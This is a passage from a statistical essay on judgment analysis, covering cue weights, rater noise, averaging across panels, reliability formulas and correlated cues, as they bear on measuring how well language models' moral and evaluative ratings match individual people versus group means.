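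The brokers, by contrast, disagreed mostly because they weighted the cues differently. When cues are independent and have two levels each, *G* can be calculated by multiplying each cue's effect on one broker's ratings by its effect on the other's, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two brokers' sums of squared effects. For all eleven cues, *G* is about 0.64. The main cues explained 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 80% in Broker B's, so their *R* values were about 0.85 and 0.89. With *C* at zero, their ratings should therefore correlate at about 0.48. Even if both had applied their policies perfectly, the correlation would have been only 0.64. Slovic reports a lower correlation, 0.32, which would require the remainders to be strongly opposed, with a *C* of about −0.7. That is hard to believe of two brokers who interpreted some combinations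 of cues in almost the same way, so the printed figure may be an error.

Knowing the cause of a disagreement can help to resolve it. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians who were selecting patients for an international study and whose judgments correlated at 0.63. After they discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, the correlation was 0.64. After they saw graphs of their own and each other's weights and talked for another hour, it rose to 0.76. For three months, doctors in another clinic could see their colleagues' fitted policies and what those policies predicted for each patient. For one pair, *G* rose from 0.54 to 0.99.

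### Does a fitted policy describe how someone judges?

Hoffman, one of the founders of this approach, also raised the main objection to it: a formula may reproduce a judge's ratings without showing how the judge arrived at them. He called his formulas "paramorphic", a word borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Hoffman also gave a mathematical example. If *X* and *Y* are two positive cues, then *X* + *Y* always equals the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*, so nobody could tell from the ratings which of the two calculations a judge had carried out.

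Psychologists have since proposed realistic alternatives to mental addition. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, suggest that people add up the effects of cues one at a time when that works, but when cues combine in more complicated ways, they rely on memories of particular past cases. A person who judges a new accident by the remembered one it most resembles might well end up with the same fitted weights as a person who adds up harm and intention.

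To observe the process more directly, Benjamin Kleinmuntz had clinical psychologists and neurologists think aloud while they made diagnoses. He turned the recordings into computer programs, which were branching sequences of questions rather than weighted sums. In 1979 he, Hillel Einhorn and Don Kleinmuntz argued that such process tracing and regression complement each other, since they describe the same judgments at different levels of detail. A recording may show that a doctor looks at the blood test first and often stops there, while a regression shows how much the blood test counts over a hundred patients, including those for whom the doctor did not stop.

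The objection refutes the view that a weight is a component of thought. Kirwan and colleagues accept this and take a fitted policy to mean only that the doctor thinks "as if" weighing the cues in that way. But this weaker reading can still justify comparing weights. If two judges' ratings change in the same way whenever harm or intention changes, both judges will treat the people they judge the same way, even if their thought processes differ.

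The process matters more for unfamiliar cases. A person who judges by comparing cases with past ones may have nothing to compare with a new kind of wrongdoing, whereas a person who adds up cues can carry on as before. Matching weights therefore justify predictions about the kinds of cases the judges have rated, but little beyond them. Researchers may have more evidence about language models. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that researchers can examine a model's internal states directly, but can only infer people's use of cues from their judgments.

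#### Cues that depend on one another

Experts often say that they read cues in combination, but a weighted sum can still describe their ratings well. Hoffman discusses a counselling psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. The psychologist said that most scores counted only when they were extreme, and that some counted only in pairs. Hoffman built a formula from this account, and its predictions correlated with the psychologist's judgments at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores.

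Slovic was not convinced by results like this, which persuaded many researchers that people judge more simply than they think. Combinations of cues explained only 7% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 5% in Broker B's, but variance is a squared measure, which makes small effects look even smaller. Measured in points on the rating scale, combinations made up 27% of all the effects on Broker A's ratings and 19% of those on Broker B's.

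In one of these combinations, Broker A's view of dividends depended on whether profit margins were rising or falling. He preferred a high dividend when margins were falling, because it made up for poor prospects, and a low dividend when they were rising, because it suggested that the company was investing in growth. Over all 128 companies the two preferences nearly cancelled, leaving an average effect of 0.11 points. A simple list of weights can therefore miss that he had a definite and sensible view of dividends.

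The remedy is to add combinations of cues to the regression, which is possible only if the cases include enough of them. For moral judgments, an obvious combination to add is intention and outcome. Suppose one person forgives accidents completely but punishes successful malice more than failed malice, and another adds a fixed penalty for harm in every case. Both could have the same average weight for harm.

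#### What equal weights can and cannot show

The findings that most challenge this approach involve formulas whose weights were not derived from any judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights predicted outcomes better than judges did. His later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses formulas that weight every cue equally, including one for choosing the Denver police's bullets. If random or equal weights work so well, Goldberg's result needs a more modest interpretation. A formula fitted to a clinician may beat the clinician because it is perfectly consistent, not because its weights are especially good.

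Equal weights can also come close to a particular person's policy. Suppose a rule gave all eleven of Slovic's cues the same weight, each in the direction that Broker B favoured. Its policy similarity with Broker B would be about 0.78, higher than the 0.64 between Broker B and Broker A, who thought the two of them judged alike.

This shows that a judge can get fairly close to another's ratings by using roughly the right cues in the right direction. But Broker B did not weigh the cues equally, since the yearly trend in earnings moved his ratings fifteen times as far as the number of shares did. Weights also matter because they decide the rating whenever cues conflict, as when a company has rising earnings but poor prospects, or when someone does great harm by accident. A high *G* between a language model and a person is therefore convincing only if it is clearly higher than equal weights would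 produce, and even then the weights need comparing cue by cue.

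## The case for comparing a model with individual raters

Researchers who compare cue weights still have to choose whose weights to use. If everyone in a study rates the same cases, a regression on the mean ratings gives each cue the average of the raters' own weights. These averages might not match any individual rater's weights, as in the wheel-nut example.

An experiment in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* shows how much an average can differ from the individual judgments behind it. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for a man called John to do something that would cause harm only if enough people did it. Each participant judged six versions of the story, which differed in how many people wanted to do the same. The act was acceptable in all six versions to 55% of participants and unacceptable in all six to 18%. The remaining 27% changed their answers with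 the number, mostly around the point at which harm would begin. The average therefore falls as the number grows, which makes the group look mildly sensitive to the number, even though most participants ignored it and the rest reacted to it strongly. A model that matched the average in every version would resemble neither the participants who ignored the number nor those who reacted to it.

Critics of averaging conclude that researchers should compare a model with one rater at a time. They see disagreement among raters as information about how people judge, which averaging discards. Their argument is stronger if more of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people and less from slips. Researchers can measure how much comes from each.

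### Four sources of variation in ratings

Suppose two people rate three of the wheel-nut cases on a scale from 1 (not permissible at all) to 7 (completely permissible), and rate them again a week later.

| Case | Anna, first week | Anna, second week | Ben, first week | Ben, second week | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour loosens the nuts out of spite, and the car crashes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
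| A mechanic forgets to tighten the nuts, and the car crashes | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| A neighbour loosens the nuts out of spite, but the owner notices in time | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Part of the variation comes from the cases, since the case of the spiteful neighbour whose victim crashes has a much lower mean rating than the other two. Anna is also generally more severe than Ben, with an average rating of 3.5 against his 4.5. Beyond this overall difference, Anna judges the accident more harshly than the failed attempt, while Ben does the opposite. Finally, both raters' ratings shift by a point from one week to the next.

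Write *x*ᵢⱼₜ for person *j*'s rating of item *i* on occasion *t*. Then

$$x_{ijt} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *m* is the mean of all the ratings, *a*ᵢ is the distance of the item's mean from *m*, *b*ⱼ is the person's general severity, *c*ᵢⱼ is the person's own reaction to that item, and *e*ᵢⱼₜ is momentary error. For example, Anna's first rating of the mechanic is 4 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3. The variance of each part is its average square over all twelve ratings. The variances are 2.00 for items, 0.25 for severity, 0.67 for personal patterns and 0.25 for error, and they add up to the total variance.

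The accident and the failed attempt have the same mean permissibility rating, but both times they were asked, Anna considered the accident worse and Ben considered the failed attempt worse. Recruiting more people like them would make the mean more precise, but it still wouldn't show this consistent disagreement.

With only the first week's ratings, nobody could tell whether Anna's 3 for the mechanic was a settled view or a slip, because *c* and *e* would appear only as a sum. Separating the two for a particular case takes repeated ratings. (Policy capturing can find the part of a personal pattern that follows the cues, but not someone's peculiar reaction to one case.)

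The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, used nearly the same breakdown in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgment. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes their account of a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

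Kahneman and his co-authors call differences in general severity level noise. Pattern noise arises when judges respond differently to particular cases. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, repeat the book's example of judges who are harsher than average but relatively lenient towards white-collar criminals. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue or good weather. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer specialists, gives the book's formula for the total:

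$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

The formula counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. That suits a court, where any difference between judges is unfair to defendants. It is less useful for deciding whether people have different policies, because it groups a judge who is always lenient about fraud with one who was lenient once on a sunny day.

### Shared and private taste

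Research on beauty has measured the stable part separately. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the attractiveness of faces twice to separate private taste, a person's lasting preferences for particular faces, from error. Shared and private taste contributed about equally. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks twice, a week apart. About half followed their own taste, and the others guessed what people in general would like. The table shows the first group's results beside the invented wheel-nut ratings.

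| Source of variation | Wheel-nut example | Men's faces | Abstract artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 63% | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Raters' general severity | 8% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Personal patterns | 21% | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Momentary error | 8% | 18.2% | 22.6% |

(Differences between the two sessions make up the remaining 1.5% for faces and 1.8% for artworks.)

For artworks, personal patterns in the ratings were nearly three times as large as differences in the works' general appeal. A woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, whereas the ratings of two different women correlated at about 0.2. Much of the disagreement about these works therefore reflected consistent personal taste rather than error.

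The average liking of the artworks was nevertheless very reliable, at 0.92. If *n* raters correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability of their mean is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 47 raters and *r* = 0.2, this comes to 0.92. Another group of similar people would therefore produce nearly the same average, even if the people within each group disagreed. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a reliability of 0.976 for the mean beauty ratings of a standard set of photographs, although individuals' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.40.

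The amount of private taste depends on the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people who rated unfamiliar faces on gender agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.87 and with other people's at 0.79, so nearly all of the stable part of their judgments was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so more of the stable part was individual. Remembering and repeating earlier answers could inflate raters' agreement with themselves, but an experiment in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory contributed little to repeated ratings of beauty.

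Personal patterns might come from weighing qualities differently or from one-off reactions, such as a fondness for a painting that recalls a childhood home. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared these explanations on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters by fitting statistical models that let people differ in more and more ways and checking which best predicted the judgments of new people. For faces, it was generally enough to let people differ in how strongly they favored the same qualities. For artworks, some people favored opposite qualities. Most raters preferred one end of the range from abstract to figurative art, but 28% preferred the other, so the average doesn't indicate which kind of painting those raters like. Knowing 20 of a person's ratings improved the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by about 0.03 for attractiveness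 and 0.09 for artworks. The average is therefore a much better guide to an individual's view of faces than of art.

Moral ratings could resemble either. The closest evidence concerns emotion. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each person rated how they would appraise 30 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. A person's departures from the consensus in one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their departures in the other half. Random clicking would not produce that correlation, but a lasting habit of choosing high numbers might, so the result does not establish that people weighed the facts of the scenarios differently. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats a rater's general severity as ambiguous and counts only rater-by-item patterns as personal differences.

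### Disagreement in labelled data

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they pay people to label examples, such as comments that may be hateful. They commonly combine the labels into a single answer and treat disagreement as error. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the idea that every example has one correct label. Barbara Plank later proposed a more neutral name for such disagreement, "human label variation". According to Chew, Eckman and colleagues in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), both hold that people often disagree about subjective matters because they understood the example differently, not because someone made a mistake.

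Davani and colleagues (2022) acted on this idea by training one network to predict each rater's labels separately. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how each juror would label an example. Whether the disagreement between raters is real is a separate question from how well models can predict individuals and who should sit on the jury.

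Other researchers remove the labels that stand out. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) uses texts that people had sorted into moral categories such as authority and degradation. Its method discards a person's label if it doesn't match the labels of similar texts, after which the remaining raters agree more. But agreement would rise whether the discarded labels were mistakes or minority views. If most raters were like Ben, a method of this kind could delete Anna's opinion of every accident.

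Chew and colleagues propose examining the disagreement among raters before deciding how to handle it. If nearly all of it comes from a few items that everyone finds hard, it is reasonable to assume a single truth. If it depends on particular people, or on particular pairs of people who understand each other, each rater may have their own stable interpretation. They tried this on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Departures from the consensus varied more between items than between people, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the scale of their statistical model. The sentences therefore explained much of the disagreement, as one might expect of a task close to logic.

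#### Chatbot safety

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to study disagreement about whether a chatbot's answers are safe. For one part of it, 123 raters in the United States all read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any question counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The other 104 judged the conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure in the rest.

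In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way around. Part of that gap comes from taking a majority, since a conversation that 45% of raters call unsafe then counts as safe. Raters from the same background also disagreed among themselves. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, but by two others White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

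The gap runs almost entirely in one direction, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, mentions a similar result for the demographic groups in DICES, which differed more in how readily they called a conversation unsafe than in which conversations they singled out. These are differences in severity, one of the four sources of variation. DICES is weaker evidence of personal patterns, since each person judged each conversation only once. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from noise.

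### An average depends on its panel

Resnick and colleagues warn that labels from one group of people, such as workers on the website Mechanical Turk, may not hold for another. Narayanan found an extreme case in a collection of 1,600 summaries. Sixteen computer programs had each summarized the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and compared its ratings with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average.

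| Quality | Model and experts' mean | Model and crowdworkers' mean | Experts' mean and crowdworkers' mean | One crowdworker and the mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher would report that the model agrees moderately well with people if they had only the experts' ratings, and not at all if they had only the crowdworkers'. Careless crowdworkers can't explain this difference, because they agreed with one another. The reliability of the average coherence rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both groups would have passed a reliability check. A weak model doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average no better than the model did. Across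 six models of increasing size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

The two panels seem to have rated different things. The experts' ratings depended on which program had written the summary, and this explained 18% to 34% of the variance. The program made no detectable difference to the crowdworkers' ratings, but those did depend on the original article, as though the crowdworkers were responding to something that all sixteen summaries of it shared.

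This does not show that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. Their agreement on a standard index rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, who rated once and anonymously, reached 0.49. Narayanan does not identify why the two groups differed, and warns against treating the difference as proof that crowdworkers do poor work.

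Panels that have almost nothing in common are surely unusual. In the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, one model closely matched the average moral ratings of men and women, young and old, which it could not have done if those groups' averages had differed much. In a milder example from Higashi, a different sample of people rated the same artworks, and far fewer of them had preferences opposite to the majority's.

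Naming the panel makes a claim about averages precise but also narrower, since "matches the mean of these three experts" is not a statement about people in general. Comparing the model with individuals doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to choose whom to recruit. But it would have immediately exposed the split between the two panels, which pooling all eight raters into one mean would have hidden.

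### Careless and changeable raters

The main objection to comparing a model with individual raters is that much of their disagreement is not worth preserving, because people click through surveys without thinking or would answer differently tomorrow. The removal of 19 of the 123 raters from DICES suggests that carelessness is common enough to matter. It is harder to find out whether people hold steady moral views, because participants answer each question only once in most surveys of moral preferences for AI.

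Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants the same questions up to twenty times. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They were told facts such as how many years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to be included, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices. The same six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts changed to make the repetition less obvious.

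People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy choices, but gave a different one 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six choices. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed sides.

This instability is too small to explain the disagreement. In one of the controversial choices, participants gave the kidney to one patient 53% of the time and to the other 47%. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin twenty times, each person's more frequent answer would have made up about 59% of their answers, but the actual figure was 86%. Two answers from the same person would therefore match about three times in four, and two answers from different people only about half the time. The nearly even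 split came mostly from people who consistently held different views.

A further analysis by Boerstler and colleagues gives the sceptics more support. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to choose one patient from every possible pair. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

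The method probably understates the gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others. The self-agreement comparison used models fitted to only sixty answers each, too few to capture a person's policy accurately. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, models of the same participant agreed on only 88.6% of the pairs. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of a person's sessions, with up to ten times as much data, so fitting errors reduced agreement less there.

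Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers either. For the evenly split choice, people spent 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers most often when their own fitted weights made the two patients nearly equal, as someone with a fixed policy and a little error would. Some may have been indifferent. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish the answers a rater finds acceptable from the one the rater picks when the form allows only one. A person who considers both patients equally deserving may pick different ones on different days without changing their view.

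People also tend to stand by answers that differ from the consensus. Two months after labelling the sentence pairs, the four raters in Chew and colleagues' data reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The fitted odds imply that a typical rater departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but rejected their own earlier answer only about 7% of the time. The 7% figure is rough because there were only four raters, and the true value could be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

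Unstable answers make it harder in practice to compare a model with individuals. Close calls reveal the most about a person's weights, because a small difference in weight can decide them, but people are also least consistent on them. If someone gives their usual answer to such a question 86% of the time, a model that always gives that answer will still seem to disagree with them about once in seven tries, unless the researcher asks the person more than once.

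## What averaging does to a correlation, and when different weights give the same ratings

Averaging people's ratings removes most of their errors and blends their different weights. Algebra shows how much each effect can raise a model's correlation with a panel's mean rating.

### What the mean of a panel measures

Suppose that each person's rating is a weighted sum of cues plus an error. Write *C*ᵢ₁ and *C*ᵢ₂ for the levels of two cues in case *i*, and *β*ⱼ₁ and *β*ⱼ₂ for the weights that person *j* gives them. Then

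$$x_{ij} = \beta_{j1}C_{i1} + \beta_{j2}C_{i2} + e_{ij}$$

(A constant would not affect any correlation, so the formula omits it. More cues would simply add more terms.) Adding up the ratings of *K* people and dividing by *K* gives

$$\bar{x}_i = \bar\beta_1 C_{i1} + \bar\beta_2 C_{i2} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_{ij}$$

where each *β* with a bar is the average of the *K* people's weights for that cue. If the errors are independent and each has variance *σ*², their sum has variance *Kσ*². Dividing the sum by *K* divides its variance by *K*², which leaves *σ*²/*K*. The average weights don't shrink in this way, however many people take part.

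People also don't count equally in the average. Someone who uses the whole scale has larger weights than someone who stays near the middle, so their ratings affect the average more. If half of a panel considers only harm, the other half considers only intention, and the first half spreads its ratings twice as widely, harm will have twice the weight of intention in the average.

Now suppose that a model rates the same cases with weights *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ and makes no errors. If the cues are independent and standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the covariance of two weighted sums is found by multiplying their weights cue by cue and adding the products. The model's correlation with the panel's mean is therefore

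$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\gamma_1\bar\beta_1 + \gamma_2\bar\beta_2}{\sqrt{\gamma_1^2+\gamma_2^2}\;\sqrt{\bar\beta_1^2+\bar\beta_2^2+\sigma^2/K}}$$

and its correlation with one person's ratings is

$$r_j = \frac{\gamma_1\beta_{j1} + \gamma_2\beta_{j2}}{\sqrt{\gamma_1^2+\gamma_2^2}\;\sqrt{\beta_{j1}^2+\beta_{j2}^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The only differences are whose weights appear and whether the error variance is divided by *K*.

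In the wheel-nut example, half of the raters consider only harm and half consider only intention. Higher numbers mean harsher ratings, so the first group's weights on harm and intention are 1 and 0, and the second group's are 0 and 1. The average weights are ½ and ½, the same as the model's. With a very large panel, the error term disappears and the model's correlation with the mean is 1.00. Its correlation with any one person's policy, leaving out that person's errors, is ½ divided by √½, or 0.71. If half the variance in each person's ratings is error (*σ*² = 1), the model's correlation with those ratings is 0.50.

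The model's correlation with the mean is high even when the panel is small. It is 0.99 with 100 raters, 50 of each kind, and 0.91 with ten.

Each rater's ratings correlate with the large panel's mean at only 0.50, so the model matches that mean much more closely than any of them does. GPT-4.5 likewise outperformed all 555 people in the study of everyday norms.

Comparing the model with individual ratings doesn't reveal that its policy differs from everyone's. Two people who both consider only harm have identical policies, but because of their errors, their ratings correlate at 0.50. The model's ratings also correlate at 0.50 with either person's, because in the two-judge equation its perfect consistency exactly offsets its lower *G* of 0.71. A researcher who looked at these correlations would conclude that the model agrees with each rater as well as a like-minded person does.

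If 80% of the panel considers only harm and 20% considers only intention, the average weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A model that copied the majority and ignored intention, the only thing that matters to the minority, would still correlate at 0.97 with the mean rating of a large panel. GPT-5 reached the same correlation on the 144 moral scenarios, though those involve more than two cues and the people who rated them surely didn't split into two such distinct groups.

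### Three panels that look the same

Many other panels would produce the same figures as the wheel-nut panel. Suppose three very large panels rate cases using four independent cues: harm, intention, the victim's vulnerability and whether the act broke a promise. For each panel, a model uses the panel's average weights and makes no errors.

| Panel | Two people's ratings, on average | Model and panel mean | Model and one person's ratings | Model and one person's policy |
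|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same policy, and 75% of the variance in each person's ratings is error | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half consider only harm and half only intention, and 50% of the variance is error | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Each quarter of the panel considers a different single cue, and nobody makes errors | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last column differs. The claim that the model shares people's judgment and lacks their errors would be true of the panel with one policy and false of the panel with four. Correlations between the model's ratings and the panel's can't distinguish these panels, but repeated ratings can. People's ratings would correlate with their own earlier ratings at 0.25 in the panel with one policy, 0.50 with two and 1.00 with four.

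The women who rated abstract artworks twice are a real case between these extremes. Each woman's ratings correlated at about 0.2 with another woman's and 0.71 with her own earlier ratings. If a model perfectly predicted the average liking of a very large panel of such women, its predictions would correlate with one woman's ratings at about √0.2, or 0.45. Dividing by √0.71 to allow for errors in her ratings raises this only to 0.53, so the model would still be a mediocre match for her lasting taste.

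A similar rule applies to policies. If people all use the same amount of the scale, the average correlation between their policies and the panel's average policy is the square root of the average *G* between pairs of people. The two stockbrokers had a *G* of about 0.64. In a large panel whose members differed as much as they did, the policy of a model with exactly the average weights would correlate about 0.80 with a typical member's policy.

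### Reliability and the highest possible match

A panel's mean still contains some error, which limits how well any model can match it. The limit depends on the mean's reliability, the share of its variation that would recur with a new panel of the same size. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for this reliability in 1910. That formula gave the 0.92 for the average liking of artworks.

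To derive it, standardise each person's ratings so that they have a variance of 1, and let *r* be the average correlation between pairs of people. The variance of the mean of *K* people's ratings is the sum of all their variances and covariances divided by *K*²:

$$\frac{K + K(K-1)r}{K^2} = \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The part of the mean rating that would recur with a new panel has variance *r*, because only that part makes two people's ratings correlate. Dividing *r* by the variance of the mean gives the Spearman-Brown formula, *Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*).

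The sixteen managers who graded business decisions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.158. The reliability of their mean grades is therefore 16 × 0.158 divided by 1 + 15 × 0.158, or about 0.75. A model whose grades exactly matched the average for all managers of this kind would correlate with these sixteen managers' mean at about 0.87, the square root of the reliability. This calculation is approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlations and these are rank correlations. Claude's correlation with the mean was 0.715, about 83% of the maximum. Raising the maximum to 0.95 would have required about 50 managers.

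By the same algebra, if each person's ratings are standardised, a model's average correlation with individuals equals its correlation with their mean rating multiplied by the standard deviation of that mean. For the managers, that standard deviation is about 0.46. Claude's correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.33 with individual managers, which is higher than the correlation of 0.158 between two managers.

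Averaging people's ratings can turn a model's weak agreement with individuals into much stronger agreement with their mean, and the increase is largest when people agree least with one another. But if the model's correlations with individuals average zero, its correlation with the mean is also zero.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings of advertisements and a rater equivalence of about two. Together, these figures imply that two people's ratings correlate at about 0.3 on average, and that the highest possible correlation with the mean of all 36 people is about 0.97. GPT-5's correlation is only slightly lower than Claude's, but it is much further below its maximum. Error in the panel's mean explains part of Claude's gap from a perfect correlation, but hardly any of GPT-5's.

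With 100 raters, the mean would have a reliability of about 0.97 in all three imaginary panels, whether or not their members shared a policy. This is because the formula uses only the average correlation between people, which is 0.25 in each panel. Pairs can also vary widely around the average correlation. The correlations between pairs of managers that Ozturk Birim and colleagues report ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. With 40 grades per manager, chance alone would seldom raise a pair's correlation from 0.16 to 0.88, so some managers probably graded much more carefully than others, or some had similar policies that the rest did not share.

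### Cues that rise and fall together

So far, the cues have been independent, which makes differences in weights as visible as possible. In most collections of moral scenarios, the cues are probably correlated, since serious harm and malicious intent tend to occur together. This correlation brings different policies' ratings closer together, even without averaging.

Take two judges who make no errors. One gives harm a weight of 3 and malice a weight of 1, and the other does the reverse. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two cues. When cues are correlated, each judge's weight for harm also contributes to the covariance through the other judge's weight for malice. Their ratings therefore correlate at

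$$\frac{(3\times1 + 1\times3) + \rho\,(3\times3 + 1\times1)}{3^2 + 1^2 + 2\rho\,(3\times1)} = \frac{6+10\rho}{10+6\rho}$$

| Correlation between harm and malice | Correlation between the two judges' ratings |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The two judges are the same in every row of the table. They would look unrelated in a set of mostly accidents and failed attempts, where harm tends to be high when malice is low, but almost identical in a set where harm and malice correlate at 0.8. *G* depends on the set of cases just as much, because it is a correlation between the ratings predicted for those cases.

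When cues are correlated, two judges' ratings can correlate highly even if one judge weights a cue in the wrong direction. Suppose a third judge gives harm a weight of 3 but counts malice slightly in the agent's favour, with a weight of −1. If harm and malice correlate at 0.8, this judge's ratings correlate at 0.91 with those of the judge who gives harm a weight of 3 and malice a weight of 1.

When cues are strongly correlated, the cases that would reveal differences in weights become rare. If two cues are independent and normally distributed, about one case in twenty has one cue more than a standard deviation above average and the other more than a standard deviation below. If the cues correlate at 0.8, fewer than one in 600 does. A hospital's accident reports are mostly such cases, so a test with hardly any of them is poor preparation for judging those reports.

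#### From atrocities to kindnesses

Researchers can unintentionally produce correlated cues by choosing acts that range from terrible to admirable, because atrocities are both harmful and malicious while kindnesses are neither.

Suppose a researcher starts with a set of ordinary wrongs in which harm and malice are independent. The researcher raises both harm and malice by 2.83 standard deviations in a quarter of the cases, lowers both by the same amount in another quarter, and leaves the rest alone. Within each of these three groups, harm and malice are still independent, and the ratings of two judges with opposite priorities still correlate at 0.60. Across the whole set, however, harm and malice correlate at 0.8, and the judges' ratings correlate at 0.95. The increase comes entirely from differences between the groups, on which the two judges agree.

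This qualifies the argument that success on many varied scenarios is good evidence of shared judgment. Variety helps when it separates cues such as malice and harm, for example by including spiteful acts that fail and careless acts that kill. But a wide range in how bad the acts are can make those cues harder to separate. A set like the 160 descriptions that ran from gross cruelty to selling one's house for the needy is good for testing whether a judge can tell good from bad, but much less useful for testing how the judge weighs malice against harm.

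Correlated cues also make weights harder to estimate. When two cues correlate at 0.8, a regression needs about 2.8 times as many cases to estimate each weight as precisely as it could with uncorrelated cues. Slovic avoided this problem by inventing companies whose cues were uncorrelated.

#### Why improper models do so well

The same mathematics helps to explain the success of what Dawes, in his 1979 article, called improper linear models, whose weights do not come from finding the best fit to the data. If there are *k* standardised cues and every pair correlates at *ρ*, a formula that weights them all equally correlates with any single cue at

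$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With ten independent cues, this correlation is only 0.32. It rises to 0.74 if the cues correlate at 0.5, and to 0.91 if they correlate at 0.8. A rule that uses ten cues equally can therefore give nearly the same ratings as a judge who uses only one of them. The same formula gives the standard deviation of a panel's mean, with raters in place of cues. In both cases, averaging keeps what the cues or raters have in common.

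Dawes welcomed this because it means people can often predict something without knowing the right weights. But it also makes the weights harder to infer from the predictions, because the less the weights affect the ratings, the less we can learn about them from a match between ratings.

### Older warnings about group averages

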